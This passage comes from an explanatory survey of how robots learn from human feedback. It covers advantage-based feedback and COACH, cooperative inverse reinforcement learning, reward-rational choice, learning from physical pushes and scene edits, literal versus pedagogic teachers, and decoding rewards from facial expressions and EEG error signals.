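| Good | Alright (getting worse) | −10.8 | −18 |

The improving dog received significantly better feedback than the other two dogs, whose feedback did not differ detectably. TAMER's model of the trainer cannot account for the improving dog's better feedback.

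### Advantage as a model of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback resembles an action's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over all actions, weighted by how often the agent picks each one in that state.

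Suppose the tea robot can ask whether the person has finished, leave the glass alone or take it, and that these actions are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.1. A new robot picks each action a third of the time, so its average value is 1.7 / 3, or about 0.57. After some training, it asks 90% of the time and picks each of the other actions 5% of the time, so its average rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.935.

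| Action | Value | Advantage for the new robot | Advantage for the trained robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 1 | +0.43 | +0.07 |
| Leave the glass | 0.6 | +0.03 | −0.34 |
| Take the glass | 0.1 | −0.47 | −0.84 |

The observer faintly praises the agent for leaving the glass at first and clearly rebukes it later, although the action and its value have not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar three-action argument to show that feedback based on advantage can change sign. Praise for asking also shrinks towards zero as asking becomes routine. Animal trainers deliberately follow a similar pattern, rewarding a step in the right direction until the animal has mastered it and praising large improvements more than small ones.

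Participants in these experiments did not follow the formula exactly. The steady dog behaved as it always had, so its advantage was zero, yet it received the lowest average score. Participants apparently also judged it against their instructions, which asked for the fastest permitted route. In the longer garden experiment by Ho and colleagues, praise for correct steps should have fallen to zero after seven days of perfect behaviour, but it was still around 0.43 on a scale that ended at 1. Both results fit the idea that people judge an action partly by what the learner usually does and partly by what it ought to do.

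A trainer who reports advantage also has to know how the agent usually behaves. In the shorter experiment with an improving dog, participants' ratings of the dog's ability followed its actual ability closely, with an average correlation of 0.95. Their ratings of its improvement since the previous day followed the actual change much less closely, with a correlation of 0.44. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more actions to judge improvement than to judge ability.

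### How COACH learns

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, removes the critic and puts the human observer in its place. After each action the agent adjusts its policy by

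Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, f is the observer's feedback and α is a learning rate that sets the size of the adjustment. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves it unchanged.

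In a standard version of such a policy with α = 0.5, if a robot is choosing among three equally likely actions, a single +1 for one of them raises its probability from 33% to 45%. A single −1 would instead lower it to 23%.

Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the extra feedback the agent gets on actions it takes more often. It also lets COACH learn from some feedback that isn't purely the advantage. If a trainer adds the same amount of praise or criticism to every action in a situation, the extra adjustments cancel out on average. Praise given only for correct actions does not cancel, but it still pushes the policy in the right direction.

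MacGlashan and colleagues show that the policy approaches a local optimum if the feedback, on average, equals the advantage or differs from it only by a constant. At a local optimum, no small change would improve the policy, but a very different policy might still be better.

### Simulated trainers and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard method for maximising reward, in a 40-cell grid. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback. The first was ordinary task reward, with +5 at the goal and −1 on forbidden cells. The second added +1 whenever the agent chose a correct action, and the third was the exact advantage of each action. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

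| Algorithm | Task reward | Feedback on correct actions | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best | Failed, because it went in loops | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts |
| TAMER | Could fail to learn | Slightly better than COACH | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved |
| COACH | Poor, but reasonable once feedback also affected earlier steps | Good | Best |

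Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, and COACH's performance dropped least with the other kinds. However, the comparison used a computer that calculates exact advantages as a trainer, and no such trainer will be available in practice. It also used a simplified TAMER. By the rule given in the paper, this version adds a fixed share of each signal to its prediction, whereas Knox and Stone's algorithm first subtracts the prediction from the signal. The simplified version's failures are therefore weak evidence about the original TAMER.

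For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds before. It also applied the signal to earlier actions, with decreasing weight. After a +1, an action one second earlier received about a fifth of the full weight. After a +4, an action a minute earlier received more than 80% of it, so the trainer could reward a long sequence with a single press.

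The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, each in less than two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and pressed +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several lessons, and it tended to forget earlier lessons as it learned new ones.

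MacGlashan and colleagues attributed the forgetting to the way TAMER treats each signal as the correct size of the reward. They had rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still when it saw the ball, and separately for moving forward when it saw the cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it then moved forward. This could happen if, for example, the robot predicted a reward of 3 for staying and 2.9 for moving. If it corrects a tenth of its error after each signal, a reward of +1 lowers its prediction for staying to 2.8, which is below its prediction for moving. In COACH, any positive signal makes the rewarded action more likely.

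This shows a weakness in TAMER, but the robot study is limited evidence of how well COACH works with other trainers, because the only trainer was a co-author of the paper who knew how the algorithm worked and used strategies that suited it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* also describes deep COACH, an extension that learns from raw screen images, but calls its test tasks simplistic. Deep COACH, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), relies on unsupervised training before the human feedback begins.

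### Trainers with a different style

All these methods assume something about the trainer's style, and an agent can learn the wrong lesson when the assumption is false. Griffith and colleagues tested this by giving policy shaping the wrong value of C, the trainer's consistency. When the true value was 0.8 but the agent assumed 0.55, the feedback was almost useless. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in their two games, but they warn that trusting the feedback too much can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. An agent that confused a trainer who mostly rewards with one who mostly punishes would learn the opposite lesson from silence.

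Real trainers differ in what they reward. In the first garden experiment, 15 of the 39 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as methods that treat feedback as right-or-wrong labels assume. Another 16 judged steps by the type of tile and rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned beforehand that the goal was to reach the house, so they had not misunderstood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to teach the dogs to stay on the path first and the rest later. An agent that took their praise as a label for the best action would learn that walking away from the house was as good as walking towards it.

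The agent can instead learn the trainer's style. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that Loftin's model can estimate from experience how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. Once the agent is confident about the right action in some situations, it can track how often the trainer stays silent after that action. Griffith and colleagues likewise propose estimating C while the agent learns. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network that treats an action's true correctness as a hidden variable behind the labels. In simulations, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

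Designers can also look for an algorithm that works with several styles of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH with three kinds: rewards, labels for correct actions, and advantages. They found that it could perform suboptimally with all three, including the advantages it was designed for, and proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with each. This proof is a stronger guarantee than a good result in a simulated game, but it covers only trainers who give one of these three kinds of feedback.

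Both answers are easier to apply when a trainer's style stays the same. But the trainers in Sophie's Kitchen, and some of Knox and Stone's, adapted their style to the learner. An agent's estimate of a trainer's style may therefore be out of date if it relies on feedback given before the trainer had worked out how the agent learns.

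## The reaction as a choice made by a cooperative partner

On the cooperative view, the person observing a robot is a second actor, and her choice of reaction reveals what she wants. The person on the sofa wants her evening to go well, and her home robot is there to help. When it takes her glass of tea, she can say something, grab its arm, fetch the glass back herself or put up with the loss. Trainers who change their style as a robot learns are also choosing their reactions, because they are trying to make their feedback work.

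### Two players, one reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. In its standard form, a robot watches a person do a task and assumes that she does it as efficiently as she can. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two problems with this approach. First, the robot may adopt the person's reward as its own, so that after correctly inferring that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, efficient behaviour can teach the robot too little, because a person who makes her coffee as quickly as possible never shows it where she keeps the spare supplies.

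Their alternative is a game in which the person and the robot act in the same environment and see each other's actions. The reward for each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions and θ stands for what she wants. Both players receive this reward, but only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and the person knows these probabilities.

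Neither player needs a separate incentive to teach or to learn. The robot can get more reward once it knows θ, so it gains from watching and asking. The person's reward depends partly on what the robot does later, so she can gain by giving up a little reward now to inform it. For example, if she looks up from her book to say "I'm still drinking that," she briefly interrupts her reading, but the robot may leave her tea alone on many later evenings.

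Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and makes two items. The robot sees what she made, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples. The robot infers that she probably much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. One of each is her better choice when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas a person who ignored the robot would choose it only at 0.5.

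In simulations, a person steered a robot around a grid before the robot took over. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, a simulated person who chose an instructive route taught the robot significantly better than one who maximised her own reward. The robot did best when it expected her to be somewhat imperfect. It learned nothing from her route if it expected her to act randomly, and if it expected her to act perfectly, it could not distinguish between the many reward functions that would have led to the same route.

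All of these teachers were programs. The theory also describes the best pair of strategies for players who can agree on them in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that such agreement is infeasible with real people, and they leave open how a person and a robot would arrive at matching strategies without it.

### From a response to a wish

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe for interpreting a response without solving the whole game. A designer first specifies the set of responses the person could have given. The designer then specifies a grounding, which maps each response to the robot behaviour it stands for. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour and has no score for the word "no". The probability that she gives response *c* is then

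P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the expected reward of the behaviour that *c* stands for, and the sum covers every response c′ she could have given. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably she picks the best response. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best response.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that people settle for a good enough option. If a designer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best on average, this form adds no further assumptions about that person.

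Suppose the person on the sofa can say "no", which stands for leaving the glass, or stay silent, which stands for letting the robot take it. If she wants her tea, leaving is worth 1 and taking is worth −1. If she doesn't mind, leaving is worth 0 and taking is worth 1 for the tidier table. The robot starts at even odds and hears "no":

| β | P("no") if she wants the tea | P("no") if she does not mind | P(she wants it), given "no" |
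|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The earlier calculation for a frown simply assumed two such probabilities. Here they follow from her possible wishes and from β, so a designer can apply the same method to responses that have little else in common:

| Response | What else she could have done | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
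| Saying "no" | Said something else, or nothing | Any behaviour that fits the word |
| Pushing the arm away | Pushed it in another direction or by another distance | The planned movement, bent to pass through the point where she pushed the arm |
| Putting the glass back | Left it by the sink | The same evening, but with the glass on the table |

A robot told "no" could comply in many ways, including by standing still. Jeon and colleagues discuss a similar instruction, "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so. The robot can therefore rule out some literal readings by considering what else the person could have said.

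A person who pushes the arm chooses one movement from many, so the push can also indicate where the arm should have gone. Putting the glass back is closest to what Jeon and colleagues call an improvement, a comparison between what the robot did and a better version. A robot that wasn't watching can also learn from finding the glass back in place. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up by a door, which show that somebody cared enough to arrange them.

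The recipe can treat simple approval and disapproval in the same way. Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the behaviour the person expected, so a punishment means the robot did worse than expected. They base this on MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people judge a learner against its earlier behaviour.

Nobody directly observes which responses were available to a person, and Jeon and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong set can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, if a person could not have pushed the robot's arm because she had a baby on her lap, her failure to push it is not evidence of what she wants.

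### Learning from a push

Pushes were one of the earlier cases from which Jeon and colleagues built their recipe. Most robot arms designed for physical contact treat a push as a disturbance. They yield like a spring and return to their planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, bring together work from 2017 and 2018 in which a push instead changes what the robot is trying to do. They describe the cooperative game as the most general version of their problem, but a robot arm has to respond in a fraction of a second, so they use a series of approximations:

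1. The robot plans the best path according to its current weights for features such as the cup's angle and its closeness to the table.
2. When the person pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of the planned path smoothly around the push. It treats the result as the path she intended.
3. It compares the features of the two paths and adjusts its weights by θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ_intended − Φ_planned), where Φ lists the feature totals along a path and α is again the learning rate.
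4. It plans a new path with the new weights.

If closeness to the table totals 0.3 on the planned path and 0.6 on the intended one, and α is 0.5, the weight for closeness rises by 0.15. Because the robot has changed its estimate of what the person wants, it can use the new estimate in other situations. For example, after someone pushes it away from one obstacle, it can also keep further from the next.

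Ten people tested the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. In the three tasks, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got movements closer to the desired ones. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for a robot that only yielded to pushes. They did not find it significantly more predictable. The researchers chose the desired movements and showed them to participants in advance. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can infer a goal that the person already has clearly in mind, which is easier than inferring one that the person may not have fully settled.

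A push usually changes more than the person intends. Someone who presses the arm towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot learns that she likes tilted cups. Losey and colleagues tried a version that changes only the weight of the feature the push affected most. In a study with 12 people, this version made fewer changes in the wrong direction. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, its final estimate of the objective was also better. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle better but learned the height less well. Neither version significantly reduced the time or force people needed.

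Both versions treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers connected pushes together, since a person may need several pushes to express one wish.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing a robot. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge and lengthens its path, and the robot cannot tell which change the person wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) therefore lets the person correct the scene instead of the movement. The system replays one fixed robot movement while she moves the objects until the movement becomes acceptable. At the tea table, the arm would repeat the same sweep while she slid her glass out of its way.

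The arm's movement stays the same, so she cannot be objecting to its speed or posture. Ngui and colleagues conclude that only the moved object can explain her edit. The edit is still somewhat ambiguous, because sliding a glass away from the robot also changes its distance from everything else on the table.

Their method, FERRET, learns from traces, which are sequences that run from an unacceptable state to an acceptable one. A neural network learns to give each state a score for how strongly it shows the thing to avoid, and training pushes this score down along each trace. In one version, the relational model, the network receives every object's position relative to the robot's hand, its type, properties such as whether it is open or fragile, and the properties of anything the robot is carrying. It scores each object separately with the same function *g* and combines the results:

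φ = softplus(τ · log Σ exp(g(object) / τ))

The researchers set τ to 0.5 and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Softplus is a smooth function that keeps the result positive. Objects with high scores contribute most to the sum. Since the network uses relative positions, moving a laptop 10 cm to the left gives it the same input as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, so it can learn from both kinds of correction. Two other versions use graph networks, which pass information between objects and can represent, for example, an open cup next to a laptop.

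Ngui and colleagues compared these versions with FERL, an earlier method that learns from traces of robot movement. They trained each model five times for each number of traces, using a different random starting point each time.

| What the robot had to learn | From robot movements | From scene edits |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | All models succeeded, though one graph model needed more data | The relational model succeeded; the graph models avoided too wide an area; FERL lacked the necessary information |
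| Avoid the laptop but not the cup beside it | No model identified the laptop as the cause | The relational model came close to the right answer; the graph models again avoided too much; FERL failed |
| Avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup | FERL treated open and closed cups alike; the graph models had almost no error for the closed cup | Not tested |

The task with the cup beside the laptop is the best evidence for scene edits, because the same model failed with robot movements and succeeded with edits. The open-cup task supports only the idea of giving the network information about objects. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study. Their results show what an edit can convey, but not whether people would make such edits or make them carefully enough.

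An ordinary repair at home is also less informative than these edits. The person who fetches her glass from the sink acts once, after the robot has finished, and there is no replay to confirm that the new arrangement would have satisfied her. She may also have fetched the glass only because she had since become thirsty.

### Several kinds of response at once

A person at home will use more than one kind of response. Jeon and colleagues combine them by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind, because someone may choose words more reliably than she can push a robot's heavy arm. In their simulations, demonstrations were most useful early, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better for refining what it had learned.

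*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, the 2026 analysis that found comparisons most informative in principle, adds a similar qualification. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because each one rules out many alternatives. Emergency stops left the most ambiguity, whether feedback was limited or unlimited. Even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward uncertain, so the paper's teaching algorithm first selects environments that reveal different things about the reward. The learned rewards then worked better in new environments than those from uniform teaching with the same amount of feedback. But because the algorithm selects the lessons and its constraints assume perfectly rational choices, the result is more useful for planning an agent's training than for interpreting whatever a person happens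 to do.

A person's choice between kinds of response can also be informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava with a person who could either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through the lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that considered why the person had not corrected it became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was better, and the person's decision not to switch the robot off showed how much she wanted it to reach the goal.

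This extra inference assumes that she weighed the options. If she hit the off switch only because it was nearest, the robot will infer too much from it. When simulated people chose between kinds of feedback at random, robots that assumed a deliberate choice formed badly distorted beliefs. When they chose with even moderate care, it did little harm if the robots misjudged how much care they took.

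### Literal and pedagogic teachers

The robot also has to judge whether the person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she just pursues what she wants, and pedagogic if she chooses her actions to inform the robot. The trainers who gave virtual dogs treats as messages were closer to pedagogic. A robot can assume that the person is either type, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) is one of the papers that assume she is pedagogic.

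Suppose a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and is trying to learn whether they may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either route equally often, while a pedagogic person always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts at even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. If it assumes she is pedagogic, the probability falls to zero, because she would have crossed the grass if she could. Treating a literal person as pedagogic therefore makes the robot certain without good reason, while treating a pedagogic person as literal leaves it more doubtful than it needs to be.

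Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared payoff. They rank the four combinations from best to worst, though neighbours may tie:

1. a pedagogic person with a robot that assumes she is pedagogic
2. a pedagogic person with a robot that assumes she is literal
3. a literal person with a robot that assumes she is literal
4. a literal person with a robot that assumes she is pedagogic

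A person of either type does at least as well with a robot that assumes her type as with one that assumes the other, because each robot plays its best strategy for the person it assumes. With a robot that assumes a literal person, a pedagogic person by definition does at least as well as a literal one. No combination therefore does worse than a literal person with a robot that assumes she is pedagogic, so a designer who is unsure which type the robot will meet risks less by assuming that she is literal.

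They then used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles, some safe and some costly. One group earned points only for their own moves, while the other also earned points for how well a later learner did after watching them. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly so. It had been more accurate in simulations where people behaved exactly as the model assumed. The participants were demonstrating to another person, so the sizes of the effects may not be the same for frowns or pushes at a robot.

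One reply is that the robot should allow for several levels of rationality instead of assuming that everyone teaches. People seem to vary, since the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of those who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. They then gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

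Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with a set of nine observations, which can be retold as nine evenings of tea. On three evenings she wants her tea, and she frowns twice and shrugs once. On six she doesn't, and she shrugs twice and smiles four times. A model with these frequencies predicts her reactions best. But if the robot starts each evening at even odds, a shrug leaves it there, because she shrugs a third of the time in either case. With a less accurate model, in which she shrugs two thirds of the time when she doesn't want tea, a shrug moves the robot to a probability of two thirds that she doesn't want it. This is correct, since she didn't want tea on two of the three evenings when she shrugged. The less accurate model does better here only because its error makes up for the wrong starting odds. If the robot started with the right odds, the accurate model would also bring it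 to two thirds.

Allowing for several levels of rationality can therefore limit the damage, but only if the rest of the observer model is sound, including its assumption that the observer knows what the robot did. Simulations by Jeon and colleagues partly support the reply, because a rough estimate of how carefully people choose was good enough as long as they took some care. For people who take none, Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption that they do. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, perhaps by keeping them simple, so that people need less skill to teach them well.

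## Reading faces and brain signals not meant as feedback

A person who frowns at a robot without meaning to teach it has not chosen her reaction, so the robot cannot infer her wishes by considering what else she might have done. On this view, the frown is like a symptom, such as a rash, which a doctor can learn from because earlier cases have shown which illnesses cause it. To learn from a frown, a robot likewise needs earlier examples that record both people's expressions and what they thought.

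Such reactions are attractive because they are plentiful. Cui and colleagues point out that people already scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and rebuke automatic doors, whether or not the machine can learn from it. Unlike trainers who press fewer keys as training goes on, a person who cares about the result may keep reacting for as long as she watches. The designer has to do the work instead, by building a decoder to interpret these reactions.

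### The formal problem

Cui and colleagues call this problem learning from implicit human feedback and define it by eight components:

⟨S, A, T, R^H, X^H, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

Five of these belong to ordinary reinforcement learning: the situations S, the actions A, the rule T for how actions change situations, the distribution of starting situations d₀ and the discount factor γ. R^H is the hidden reward function of the human observer, H. X^H is the set of things the sensors might record, such as a few seconds of video of her face. The observation function Ξ links the two, by giving the probability of each recording *x*:

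Ξ(x | the agent's situations and actions, R^H)

The agent has to maximise its return under R^H. The tea example used two invented values of Ξ, a 0.6 probability of a frown if the person wants her tea and a 0.1 probability if she does not mind.

The definition doesn't require exactly one recording per action. A situation includes everything that affects the observer's face, even an unwelcome message on her phone. But Cui and colleagues assume that R^H stays the same over time, while her reactions can change with her understanding of the task or the agent's behavior.

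The agent knows neither R^H nor Ξ. Cui and colleagues therefore recorded an observer's facial reactions in a situation where they knew what she wanted.

### Paying people to care about a taxi

The EMPATHIC method has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task with a known reward function, and a neural network learns to predict the rewards from their reactions. In the second, an agent uses this network to infer rewards from human reactions in a task whose reward function is unknown.

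For the first stage, 17 people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 cells. Each began with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a taxi for each of three episodes. They earned $6 for every passenger the taxi picked up, and lost $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car it hit. They exchanged their remaining chips for a gift card. The researchers intended the payments to make R^H match the task's reward function, so that they could label a recording of a face with the value of the event the person had just seen.

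Other details served to provoke reactions. The researchers let participants choose their taxi, hoping this would make them care more about it, although the choice affected only its appearance. The taxi headed for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars at random and sometimes changed its target on the way. Participants had driven a taxi beforehand, so they understood the game. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes", but not that an agent might learn from those reactions.

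### From a face to a reward

Two of the researchers watched the videos without seeing the game and marked every smile, pout, raised eyebrow, frown, nod, headshake and eye-roll. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods tended to follow good ones, most often about 1.5 seconds later. Smiles were common but were not strongly associated with either, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise. Reactions to roadblocks and parked cars looked much alike, even though the penalty for one was five times as large as for the other.

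Across all gestures, reactions were most likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Early reactions may be anticipation, since a spectator can see that a taxi is about to hit a car. The researchers used an automatic search to choose the decoder's time window from this range. The best window started at the event, so the decoder has to observe the person's face after an action before it can judge that action.

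The decoder works in three steps:

1. Existing software, OpenFace, measures the position of the head and the activity of individual facial muscle groups in each video frame. A further calculation picks out the rhythm of head movements, which helps to identify nods and headshakes.
2. The system merges neighbouring frames and collects the measurements for the whole window.
3. A neural network turns them into three probabilities, one for each possible reward: +6, −1 and −5. During training it also had to predict the gestures that the researchers had marked.

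The network doesn't receive the taxi's situation or its action. This loses information, since the same face can mean different things in different scenes, but it lets designers use the decoder for a task with entirely different situations and actions.

The agent combines many such predictions using Bayes' theorem. It knows the three reward values but not which object has which, so there are six possible assignments. Suppose it starts with all six equally likely and hits a parked car. From the observer's face, the decoder predicts a reward of −5 with probability 0.5, −1 with probability 0.3 and +6 with probability 0.2. The probability that parked cars are worth −5 then rises from 0.33 to 0.5. If a second crash produces the same prediction, it rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 0.66. Several weak predictions can therefore establish what an object is worth, provided their errors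 are independent.

### How well EMPATHIC worked

Before relying on a network, the researchers tested whether people could infer the objects' values from the faces. Six people watched the recorded faces next to a version of the game that hid what each object was, then ranked the three objects by value. The researchers scored each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The mean score was 0.21, equivalent to ordering about 60% of the pairs of objects correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the six did better than guessing, but only one, who scored 0.57, did so significantly after correction for multiple tests.

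Cui and colleagues then tested the decoder in three ways. First, they held out one episode from each participant and had the decoder rank the objects using the participant's facial reactions in that episode. It did significantly better than chance (p = 0.0024), and still did so when trained without the marked gestures (p = 0.0207). In a related test, it mostly did badly on participants whom the human judges had also found hard to read, which suggests that some faces showed too little for either people or the decoder to use.

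In the second test, a taxi learned from live reactions. After each event it updated the probability of each of the six assignments and drove according to the most likely one. The taxi earned more than a random policy would in nine of the ten sessions, and seven sessions ended with the highest probability on assignments that lead to the best behaviour. The probability that passengers were the most valuable became high in only three sessions. The observers were friends of the researchers, who ran the sessions at home because of the pandemic. They were unpaid and hadn't practised driving, so the researchers suspect that the results understate what the method can do. But the friends may have guessed what the experiment was about, so some of their reactions may have been deliberate.

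The third test applied the decoder to people's reactions to a real robot arm that was supposed to put only cans into a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original participants each watched it perform seven of eight movements, and their payment again depended on the outcome. The researchers retrained the decoder to distinguish only good from bad. They averaged its scores over each whole movement because the arm took many seconds to complete one, too long for a fixed window. When they also averaged over participants, the decoder's ranking of the eight movements agreed well with the true ranking (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034).

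These tests show that faces can carry usable information about reward when people aren't trying to teach. They cannot show how common such faces are, because the 17 participants were mostly computer science students with an average age of 20. In the second and third tests, either the people or the task was new, but not both. The robot result also relies on pooling data from 14 observers, but a robot clearing a table may have only one. All the participants were watching the agent closely, with money at stake. Someone reading on a sofa will react to the robot less often and to other things more often, so the robot must also identify which reactions are about it.

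The experiment doesn't settle whether an unintended frown reflects reward or advantage. Cui and colleagues tried to train networks to predict an action's advantage, whether it was optimal and how surprising it was, but none did better than always predicting the average. They suspect the labels caused this, because two moments a fraction of a second apart can show nearly the same face but have different advantages. Later researchers have tried to learn decoders without labels and have collected reactions to many more kinds of robot error.

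A decoder that needs only a face also creates a privacy risk. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could use it to record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without their consent, infer their views and make the messages more persuasive. They also expect a decoder to work less well for groups that were rare in its training data, and suggest training it on data from the individual user as a partial remedy.

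### Faces in place of TAMER's keys

Other researchers kept TAMER's way of learning but took feedback from a camera instead of keys. According to Cui and colleagues, DQN-TAMER (2018) used an existing classifier to identify emotions from facial expressions, then converted them into feedback by a fixed rule. Using a fixed rule avoids collecting data, but it requires assuming that a smile means the same thing in every task.

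Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, learned the conversion from a much larger group. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 pressed keys to reward or punish an agent learning to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers told some visitors that happy and sad faces would also count as feedback, but only the key presses trained the agent, because the researchers could not interpret faces accurately enough in real time in a busy museum.

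A neural network later learned from recordings of 498 people to predict from a person's face which key that person had pressed. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who thought their expressions counted as feedback, because they tended to exaggerate them. Competition between visitors raised the accuracy further. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

The study has many more participants than EMPATHIC, but it is weaker evidence about unintended reactions. EMPATHIC did not ask its participants to judge anything. In this study, a visitor who smiles broadly because she believes the agent will notice is giving explicit feedback. The network also learned from faces at moments when people had already decided to reward or punish, so its accuracy does not show how well it would read a spectator who had no keys to press and was not trying to teach.

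### Brain responses to a mistake

An observer's brain may respond when she notices an error, even if her face doesn't show it. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures this activity through electrodes on the scalp. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, describe the typical response, called an error-related potential, as a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds after the error, followed by a positive peak after 200 to 500 milliseconds. It occurs both when people make a mistake and when they watch one, although the shape differs slightly.

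The peaks are clear in an average over many errors. In one of Poole and Lee's examples, the average of 185 recordings from one person has peaks at about 250 and 350 milliseconds. But a robot has to detect the response after a single action, when other brain activity, muscle movements and electrical noise can hide it. The robot filters the signal, cuts out a window of up to a second after its action and passes that window to a classifier trained on examples of errors and correct actions. The classifier returns a probability *p* that the observer perceived an error.

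The designer then has to turn *p* into something the agent can learn from. A common choice is −1 when the classifier detects an error and +1 when it does not. The +1 treats the absence of an error signal as approval, which raises the same problem as interpreting a trainer's silence. Alternatively, the agent can learn nothing when the classifier detects no error. Researchers have looked for a brain signal that directly indicates success, but Poole and Lee consider it unclear whether the results would carry over to other tasks.

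The brain response makes credit assignment easier because it follows a noticed error by a nearly fixed delay, whereas a frown may take seconds. This helps most with sudden errors. If the robot's hand drifts slowly towards the wrong glass, the observer takes time to notice the error, and the delay starts from that unknown moment.

### Learning from an unreliable classifier

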